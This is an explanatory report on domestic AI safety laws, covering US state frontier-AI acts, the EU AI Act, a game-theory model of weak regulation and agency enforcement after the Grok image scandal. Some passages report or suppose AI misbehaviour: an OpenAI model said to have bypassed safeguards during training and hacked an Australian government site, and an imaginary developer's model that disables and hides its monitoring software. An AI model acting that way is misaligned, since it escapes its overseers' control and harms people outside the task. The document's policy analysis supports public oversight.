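# Domestic AI safety laws: mandated standards, local adaptation and competition between governments

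## What domestic AI law can do, and where its limits are said to lie

Domestic AI safety laws require companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence within a government's territory to limit the harm their systems can do. A national parliament can pass such a law, and so can a single state in a federation like the United States. Neither has to wait for other governments to agree, which is a large part of the appeal.

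Supporters of domestic AI law argue that legislatures can bind firms that would otherwise only make promises, and that governments already have agencies experienced in inspecting and fining companies. They add that different places can try different rules and drop the ones that work badly. Critics worry that a government that wants its own AI industry to grow has a reason to regulate it less strictly, and that a dangerous system built under one government's lax rules may cause harm in another's territory.

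### Law, treaty, promise and technical standard

A jurisdiction is a territory with the power to make binding law, such as Colorado or France. For AI, the European Union (EU) largely acts as one, since its AI Act applies in all its member countries. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over some part of economic life. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including those that involve software.

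A safety standard is a stated requirement on how firms build, test, document or use an AI system. It becomes mandated once a law obliges firms to meet it and penalizes those that don't. The same requirement could also appear in a treaty, a company's own policy or a technical manual, but its force would be quite different in each.

A treaty binds the governments that join it. It normally applies to companies only after those governments write its terms into their own law, so even a strong AI treaty would need domestic law to carry it out. In November 2026, a committee of British MPs called for both an international convention and a domestic bill with a regulator to enforce it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

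Voluntary commitments are not legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish documents describing how they would manage the gravest risks from their most advanced models. There is little evidence on how well developers keep such promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, cites one study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier commitments, and notes that no standardised outside audit of the newer documents exists. More recently, the heads of the leading US AI companies signed a voluntary code of conduct at the White House on 29 September 2026. It provides for independent audits and contains no sanctions, though President Trump called it morally binding (Blick, *Face aux risques de l'IA, les grandes puissances se divisent*).

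Technical standards are agreed specifications, for instance of how to run a security test. They have legal force only when a law or a contract refers to them. China uses non-binding technical standards alongside its binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* The EU has something in between, a voluntary code of practice that helps signatories comply with duties the AI Act imposes on all developers.

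Lawyers often call binding rules "hard law" and nonbinding ones "soft law". *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI rules in five jurisdictions, warns against confusing the two. The UK government has used the phrase "AI regulation" for an approach with no legally binding requirements, while the EU has used it for a law with financial penalties. People who hear the same phrase used for both may think the rules protecting them are stricter than they are.

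Binding rules can still be short-lived, however. The comparison counts President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as hard law because it required developers of very large models to report the computing power they used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. A statute is harder to undo because the legislature has to vote to repeal it.

### Why governments might manage on their own

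The argument for any AI law starts from the idea of an externality, a harm or benefit to someone outside a transaction. When a customer uses an AI image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman without her consent, the harm falls on her, not on the customer or the firm. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a standard market failure, in which a company has too little reason to spend money preventing harms that fall on third parties, or that are slow to appear and hard to trace. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

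A mandated standard helps with both problems. It penalizes carelessness, and because it covers every firm selling in that market, a careful developer no longer loses out to rivals under the same law that skip the tests. A voluntary promise doesn't give the firm that keeps it this protection.

Many of the newer proposals target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify them by size. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

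A country that passes an AI law also needs the means to enforce it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, told an audience in October that Parliament's early laws to protect child workers in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes writing rules as a small part of a process that also includes identifying problems, supervising firms, enforcing the rules and revising them.

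Domestic law has a practical advantage here because many of the agencies needed to apply it already exist, such as medical, financial and consumer regulators. Britain originally planned for these regulators to apply a shared set of AI principles in their own fields, as Tech Monitor's *The state of AI regulation around the world* described around the start of 2024. The White House has likewise suggested relying on existing agencies instead of creating a new federal regulator. However, these agencies may not be equipped to judge a frontier model. The British MPs concluded that the country needed a new regulator, and one of the gaps they listed was that no public body has a statutory power to get access to the models.

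Variation between jurisdictions is the other advantage. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote the failed bill, called the US states "laboratories of democracy" at a panel in December that Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported: they can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. There is no shortage of attempts. US state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by a count from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). (The group opposes the resulting patchwork, and the count covers AI bills in general, of which safety bills are only a part.)

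Trying several rules at once is more useful for AI than for most industries because so little is known. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while one that waits for proof leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Laws also become outdated, because the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. Some current rules, for example, identify risky models by the computing power used in training, just as developers are learning to get better results by using more of it when the model runs. If one jurisdiction makes such a mistake, others can see and avoid it, whereas a single worldwide rule would spread the mistake everywhere and leave nothing to compare it with.

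Variation between laws does burden companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, pointed on the same panel to online safety laws that require firms to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so. He expects the burden to fall hardest on smaller companies. It can also be hard to tell whether a revised law is a correction. Colorado replaced its pioneering 2024 AI act with a narrower one in 2026. This could count as a legislature learning from experience, but the Straits Times notes that others saw a response to industry complaints and federal pressure. Judging whether a weaker law is an improvement requires evidence about outcomes, which barely exists for the laws in force. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements had affected companies' practices or actual risk.

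### Where the limits are said to lie

The first doubt is whether governments will want to regulate AI strictly. Bengio and colleagues write that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and may face a choice between advancing it at home and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting comparable ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the companies that rent out computing power for AI, adds that some governments might even advertise weak rules to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes. That was a prediction by analogy, and tax rates are easier to compare across countries than safety regimes are. But similar pressure has already had effects. According to Blick, European firms worried about American and Chinese rivals obtained a delay to part of the EU's law.

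This pressure can lead to a regulatory race to the bottom, in which governments each lower their standards to help or attract firms until all of them have weaker rules than they would have chosen together. It can also lead to regulatory arbitrage, in which the rules stay the same but firms move to, or operate from, a jurisdiction with weaker ones. Arbitrage can happen without any government intending it.

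The other doubt is whether domestic law can reach AI developed abroad. An unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, can cause harm in other countries. In September 2026, for instance, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Because OpenAI is an American company, even the strictest Australian AI law would have given Australia little say over how OpenAI trained the model. Harm that occurs outside the jurisdiction whose rules allowed it is called a spillover.

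Spillovers matter more when fewer countries build the technology. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Most countries therefore use systems trained under another country's law. They can regulate how local hospitals or banks use such a system and set conditions for selling it, but these powers do less against a model that escapes its developer's control, or one that its developer has published for anyone to copy. Narayan, whose government has ample technical expertise, told his audience that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

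The two doubts are separate but reinforce each other. A government with no foreign rivals would still have little reason to prevent damage that falls entirely abroad. If it does have rivals, it also gains jobs and tax revenue by relaxing its rules, while everyone shares the danger.

### What coordination would buy, and what it would cost

The obvious response is for governments to set standards together, but Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off. Without strong international coordination, they write, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border harm and regulatory arbitrage. Some countries have far less capacity to govern AI than others, and incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. But coordination constrains national sovereignty and reduces regulatory experimentation. It can require long negotiations among countries with different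 goals, and it leaves each country less room to fit the rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. Their report makes no policy recommendations and leaves open where coordination is needed and in what form.

These costs mostly come from the same features that give domestic law its advantages, so a government can't coordinate with others and keep all its local freedom. How much freedom it should give up depends on the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* offers the sensible rule of thumb that the scope of coordination should match the reach of the externality. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts job applicants where employers use it, so the local legislature can deal with it. A system that breaks into computers on another continent needs wider coordination. Fiefia draws a similar line within the United States. He opposes a broad federal override of state laws and would leave fraud,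 deepfakes and children's online safety to the states, but he assigns catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government.

The rule is hard to apply because a few general-purpose models underlie many products. The same model could run the hiring tool and carry out the intrusion. The effects of a hiring law can stay local, but any legislature's law on how developers test the model before release affects people everywhere.

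Governments can coordinate without adopting identical rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) assumes that governments will tailor AI rules to their own security, economic and ethical priorities, as they do with finance and health care, and calls only for laws that let AI services and compliance procedures work across borders. That would remove some of the friction that worries Schruers. It wouldn't do much for safety by itself, since compatible laws can still be weak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also holds that regulation need not be identical, but emphasizes the gaps that cross-border development and use create. Whether laws leave such gaps seems the better test of coordination.

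*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) judges binding global coordination unrealistic while governments distrust each other and disagree on priorities. It recommends starting with domestic schemes and agreements between pairs of countries. The usual objection is that partial arrangements are irrelevant if the important players stay out. The paper argues in response that lasting regimes have often begun locally and grown as trust built up. That may be right, but it assumes there is enough time for trust to build.

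Recent politics supports the pessimism about a quick global deal. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. However, the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. For now, then, the rules that can penalise an AI company are mainly domestic, and they vary a good deal.

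| Jurisdiction | Approach at the start of December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One binding AI law for all member countries, backed by fines | Blick |
| US federal government | No comprehensive AI statute; executive orders, existing agencies and voluntary pledges | The Straits Times; Blick |
| US states | Binding laws in some US states, differing from one to the next | The Straits Times |
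| United Kingdom | No statute for frontier AI; a government institute tests models with developers' cooperation | Society for Computers & Law |
| China | No single AI law; binding rules on particular uses, plus non-binding technical standards | The Straits Times |

Europe, the United States and China all regulate AI and subsidise it, according to Boursorama's *Europe, Chine, États‑Unis*. It argues that the popular formula "Europe regulates, America innovates and China controls" mistakes the most visible feature of each system for the whole, and that China's rules developed gradually through repeated revision rather than through orders from the top. Two rows of the table may change soon. The British MPs want their bill in the next parliamentary session. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and a leading House bill on frontier AI is being revised so that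 it would override only the weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

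## How a law turns safety into a duty

Keeping a promise to test AI models carefully usually costs a firm more than breaking it. Suppose two rival developers would each earn $100 million from their next model if both held it back for three months of safety tests. If only one does the tests, its rival launches first and earns $130 million, while the careful firm earns $60 million. If neither does, accidents put some customers off and each earns $80 million. Both firms earn more if both test than if neither does. But each earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does: $30 million more if the rival tests, and $20 million more if it doesn't.

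A law can change this by making it expensive to skip the tests. With these invented numbers, the expected penalty would have to exceed $30 million, so a government that caught half the offenders would need fines above $60 million.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One scorecard of the promises that developers made at Seoul had given Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers C or worse, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules from CSIS, a Washington think tank. One reasonable defence of the rewrite is that a pause by one firm does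 little good if less careful rivals carry on, but that is also a reason to bind the rivals by law.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness, since a signatory that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

To turn such a promise into a duty, legislators must decide whom the law covers, what those firms must do, who writes the technical details, how to check compliance, and what happens to firms that don't comply. Three US states have done this for frontier developers. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the AI legislation database AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, came later and borrow much of California's wording.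 The EU's AI Act also sets duties for general-purpose models.

### Whom the laws cover

The American laws sort developers by computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

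Most of the duties, and all the fines in the Californian and New York penalty clauses, fall on the large developers. A developer with an enormous model and modest revenue must still report serious incidents, but neither clause lets the attorney general fine it for failing to do so, which leaves its duties not much firmer than the promises they replaced.

The New York act does not cover firms that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It also exempts academic research by universities, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

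The EU sets lower compute thresholds and has no revenue test. Basic duties begin at 10^23 operations and the heaviest at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for only three models above the American threshold of 10^26, and for about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so the real number above the American threshold may well be higher.

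Computing power is easy to define but is only a rough measure of a model's danger. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, objected to this in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, saying that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. Under SB 53, a California department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European AI Office can act faster because it can itself designate a smaller model as risky.

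### What developers must do

The central duty in all three American laws is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has become dangerously capable, what it does if one has, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally.

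The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool would not meet this definition. The European rules cover more risks, including, according to CSIS, violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

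When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This is useful because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

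Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also qualifies. The last category, the most relevant to unaligned AI, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category doesn't require anyone to be hurt. An intrusion like the one into the Australian health statistics website could probably qualify only under this category, unless someone was physically harmed.

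These are mostly process standards, which specify the steps a firm must take and record. Two common alternatives are design standards, which require a particular feature of the product, and performance standards, which require a result and let the firm choose how to reach it. SB 1047 contained a design standard requiring that developers be able to shut a model down completely. A performance standard might require a model to refuse at least 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent.

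None of the three American laws sets a limit on risk. Under SB 53, a developer could find that a model poses a serious catastrophic risk, describe the risk honestly and release the model anyway, provided its own framework allowed this.

Legislators settled for regulating process partly because they had little choice. A design standard requires them to know which features make a model safe, and a performance standard requires a test that everyone trusts. For the gravest risks, neither the knowledge nor the test exists yet. Developers also know far more about their models than any legislature does, and the models change faster than statutes. According to CSIS, EU negotiators kept the duties for general-purpose models broad for similar reasons and left the details to a code of practice.

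Politics also favored process standards. CSIS finds that the most demanding US state bills failed, while more modest bills that resembled existing industry practice became law. The shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047 and has not returned in the newer bills. The popularity of process standards may simply reflect what developers were willing to accept, so it is only weak evidence that these standards work best.

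### Who writes the technical details

In the United States, the developer largely decides which safety standards to follow. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its framework, but doesn't specify which ones or how closely the firm must follow them. New York requires the framework to describe the firm's methods "in detail", a phrase SB 53 doesn't use. New York's act also lets the responsible office write implementing rules, including additional reporting requirements, so the state can tighten its demands without another vote in the legislature.

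The EU instead splits the work between the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. For models above the 10^25 line, the Act sets out four short duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. These add to the technical documentation and copyright policy it requires for general-purpose models above the lower line. The code turns the four duties into specific measures. Experts from outside the companies led the drafting of the code, though the companies also took part. Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, headed the group on technical risk mitigation.

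The result is fairly close to what firms were already doing. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found the companies' own frameworks matched much of the code. This overlap makes compliance cheaper, but it also suggests that the first effect of these laws is to keep firms from abandoning current practice rather than to improve it.

### How governments check, and what failure costs

A government that receives only a company's published documents has to take a lot on trust, particularly because developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

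California relies on employees to report dangers and violations. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final New York act has no such protections and also lost a requirement for outside audits. California added an outside check to SB 53 in July 2025 but soon removed it.

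Illinois kept its audit requirement, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first in the US to require an audit. Under the act's engrossed text (the version prepared for a chamber's final vote), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the firm has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the firm's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

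Illinois requires an audit of compliance, which is easy to confuse with a model evaluation, in which outsiders test what the system can do. CSIS discusses the two together, but the act doesn't oblige the auditor to test anything. The EU's code of practice does call for outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts.

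The fines are small for companies of this size. California caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and its attorney general has to sue to collect them. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. The total would depend heavily on how a court counted the violations. In the EU, fines can rise with the company's revenue, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

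The laws also start at different times. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Under Article 113 of the AI Act, the European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the power to fine their providers a year later. (The delay that European firms obtained concerns a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses.)

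| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^23 operations for basic duties, 10^25 for the heaviest; smaller models by designation |
| Main duties for the top tier | Publish and follow a framework; transparency reports; internal-use summaries; whistleblower protection | Same without whistleblower protection; framework "in detail"; disclosure statement | As in California, plus disclosure statement and annual audit | Evaluate model; assess and reduce risks; report incidents; cybersecurity; documentation; copyright policy |
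| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | In the code of practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Optional; firm must disclose how far it used evaluators | Optional; same disclosure | Annual independent compliance audit | Not compulsory in the Act; code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
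| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Source | AGORA; DLA Piper | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins | CSIS; AI Act, Articles 101 and 113 |

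### One developer under four laws

Larkfield is an imaginary developer that sells in all four jurisdictions. Its new model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Larkfield releases the model in March 2027. The company's revenue is $420 million in 2026 and $650 million in 2027.

The initial training alone would have kept Larkfield below the American threshold, but the reinforcement learning puts it over. During 2027 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because that status depends on the previous year's revenue. It doesn't need a framework, but in all three US states it must publish the short transparency report and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it discovers a critical safety incident, it has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois.

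Europe treats the same company as a top-tier provider from the day it releases the model there. Because the model is twelve times over the 10^25 threshold, all six duties apply regardless of Larkfield's revenue. Larkfield can sign the code of practice or show in another way that it complies.

On 1 January 2028 Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework in each of the three US states (one document could serve for all three if it is detailed enough for New York) and send regular summaries of its internal risks. New York and Illinois also require it to file a disclosure statement before it can operate a frontier model there. In New York the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company if it is privately held, and Larkfield must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The filing requirement resembles a licence only slightly, because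 the statement covers the company's identity and ownership rather than the safety of its models, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. In Illinois, the duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days after a firm first qualifies as large, which for Larkfield is the end of March.

Suppose that in May 2028 Larkfield's engineers find that the model has been disabling its monitoring software and hiding it, and the managers decide to tell no one. If this meets the definition of a critical safety incident, Larkfield could owe $1 million in each of the three US states for a first violation, a total of just under 0.5% of its 2027 revenue. A breach of its European duties could cost around $20 million. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from a victim might well worry the managers more than either fine.

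A company that adapts Larkfield's model for hospitals would have no duties under the New York act, and the EU imposes only light transparency duties on firms that retrain someone else's model. Legislators could instead regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. This seems sensible, since a medical chatbot and a spelling checker pose quite different dangers.

### How a weak duty in the wrong place can backfire

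*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with this approach. It models a regulator, a generalist firm that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm that adapts the system for a particular market.

The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist builds the system and brings it to a safety level, β₀. Finally, the specialist may raise this to a final level, β₁. If either firm drops out, both earn nothing.

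In the simplest version safety is the only thing that firms invest in, and customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue is r × β₁, and the generalist gets a share δ of it. Each firm's costs rise with the square of its own contribution, so their profits are:

- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, then without regulation the generalist brings the system to a safety level of 0.25. The specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

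Then the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. Because the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does, the generalist can spend nothing on safety and still collect half of the slightly lower revenue. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist's profit falls almost to zero, but it complies because a tiny profit is still better than dropping out. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than it was without the law.

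| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but the drop can be larger. With these numbers, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist alone reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. The generalist ignores a minimum below that range, while a minimum above it raises safety because it requires more than the firms would have done without a rule. Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split in their own worked case and get the same fall to 0.49. They also prove that some weak minimum reduces safety in every game of this simple type,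 as long as both firms get a share of the revenue.

In the last row of the table, where both firms face a suitable minimum, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without any law. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding less safety than it promised, and the generalist knows this in advance. The law makes the promise credible, much as it would for the two rivals who skip their tests. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies openly ask for regulation.

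This result is theoretical, with no data on real developers or laws behind it, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that safety is a single number a regulator can measure, that firms entering the market always comply, and that the specialist can make up, at a cost, for whatever the generalist neglects. The last assumption seems wrong for some dangers. A firm that adapts a chatbot for hospitals probably can't do much about an AI model that hides its behaviour from its own developer. If so, neglect upstream would be worse than the result implies, since no one downstream could repair it.

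The minimum in the model is also a performance standard, which today's frontier laws don't contain. These laws place their main duties on the developer, where the model suggests some of the burden belongs. The warning applies more to governments that regulate particular uses lightly and don't regulate the underlying AI models.

### Can a developer write itself an easy plan?

If a law requires a firm to follow its own plan, the firm can write a plan that is easy to follow. California's SB 53 gives it a reason to do so. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, so a precise commitment ("we will not release a model that fails this test") creates legal risk, while a vague one ("we will consider the results of our tests") creates hardly any. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already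 in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law does not forbid that kind of change.

The usual reply is that the laws set minimum content and that others can check the rest. A developer must cover all ten topics and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Publication also lets researchers, journalists and customers compare firms' plans, which should make a weak one easy to spot. Illinois adds an auditor who sees the full documents and can recommend how the firm could improve its compliance.

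This answers part of the objection, because an audit is good at catching a firm that publishes a strong plan and then ignores it, which outsiders could otherwise hardly detect. An audit is much worse at catching a weak plan, because the auditor judges whether the firm complied with the act, and a firm that follows its own undemanding rules has complied. The minimum content requirement has a similar gap, since it guarantees that a framework addresses dangerous capabilities but not that its thresholds are sensible.

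The European duties are less exposed to this problem because the AI Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks. A provider that fully follows a poor plan could still be in breach. However, the wording is so broad that much depends on how willing the AI Office is to challenge a company over what counts as enough.

To close the gap, an American legislature could set some minimum safety levels itself or let an agency reject inadequate frameworks. Either option would require the technical judgment that legislators avoided by choosing process standards. Audits in Illinois may provide some evidence of how much audits help, but the first reports will not appear before 2028, and the public will see only versions redacted by the developers.

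## Enforcement by existing agencies

An agency with the power to reject weak safety plans would need staff who can identify them. It would also need legal authority over the company, a way to get information the company would rather not share, and a penalty large enough to influence the company's behavior. Agencies that predate the AI laws usually have only some of these.

A scandal at the start of 2026 tested many existing agencies at once. In late December 2025, users began turning ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images with Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. One nonprofit estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The commissioner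 took no position on the exact number. Many regulators relied on privacy laws that predate the technology, according to Sun's *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (2026).

### What an agency needs

Ofcom, the British regulator for broadcasting and online safety, had authority over Grok only in some of the places where people used it. A Grok account posts pictures in public threads on X, Musk's social network. Britain's Online Safety Act treats AI content that users share on such a network like content from a person, so Ofcom could investigate X. But Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. In February, Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate xAI over illegal images from the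 standalone Grok app, according to The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI's sexual images*. City AM's *ICO opens probe into Elon Musk's Grok AI over sexualised content* adds that Ofcom was still considering whether the Act's rules on pornography applied to the app.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's data protection law, had a wider reach. That law applies to any product that uses personal data, and in February the ICO opened investigations into both X and xAI. This helps explain why privacy regulators have done so much of the early work on AI. But because their powers are tied to personal data, they can do little about a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

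A court can also reject an agency's authority after the agency has acted. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Sun, a court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Most established regulators can demand information and punish a refusal. In December 2025, Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography websites, £50,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request, plus £300 for each further day without a response. But a demand doesn't help much if the company never collected the information. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had made, X replied that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI replied that it had no reliable way to count them for the standalone app. X later said that new measures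 had cut violations by about half, but gave no baseline. The new frontier laws could help older agencies by requiring companies to document risks and incidents, which would give investigators records to request.

Regulators also learn of violations from complaints. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes several reporting channels set up by the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public can't use the ordinary complaints tool to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Insiders can report those breaches through an anonymous tool, and companies that build on someone else's model have a separate channel.

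How much technical skill an agency needs depends on what it has to check. When the Garante investigated Character.AI, an American service on which people chat with artificial characters, officials opened an account with a stated age of 15, although the minimum age for Europeans was 16, and the new profile was public by default, according to Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori*. Anyone with a phone could have run that test, but finding out whether a model hides its behaviour from its developer requires access to the model, a lot of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), argues that even a law that only requires disclosure needs an agency that can recognise and verify the relevant facts.

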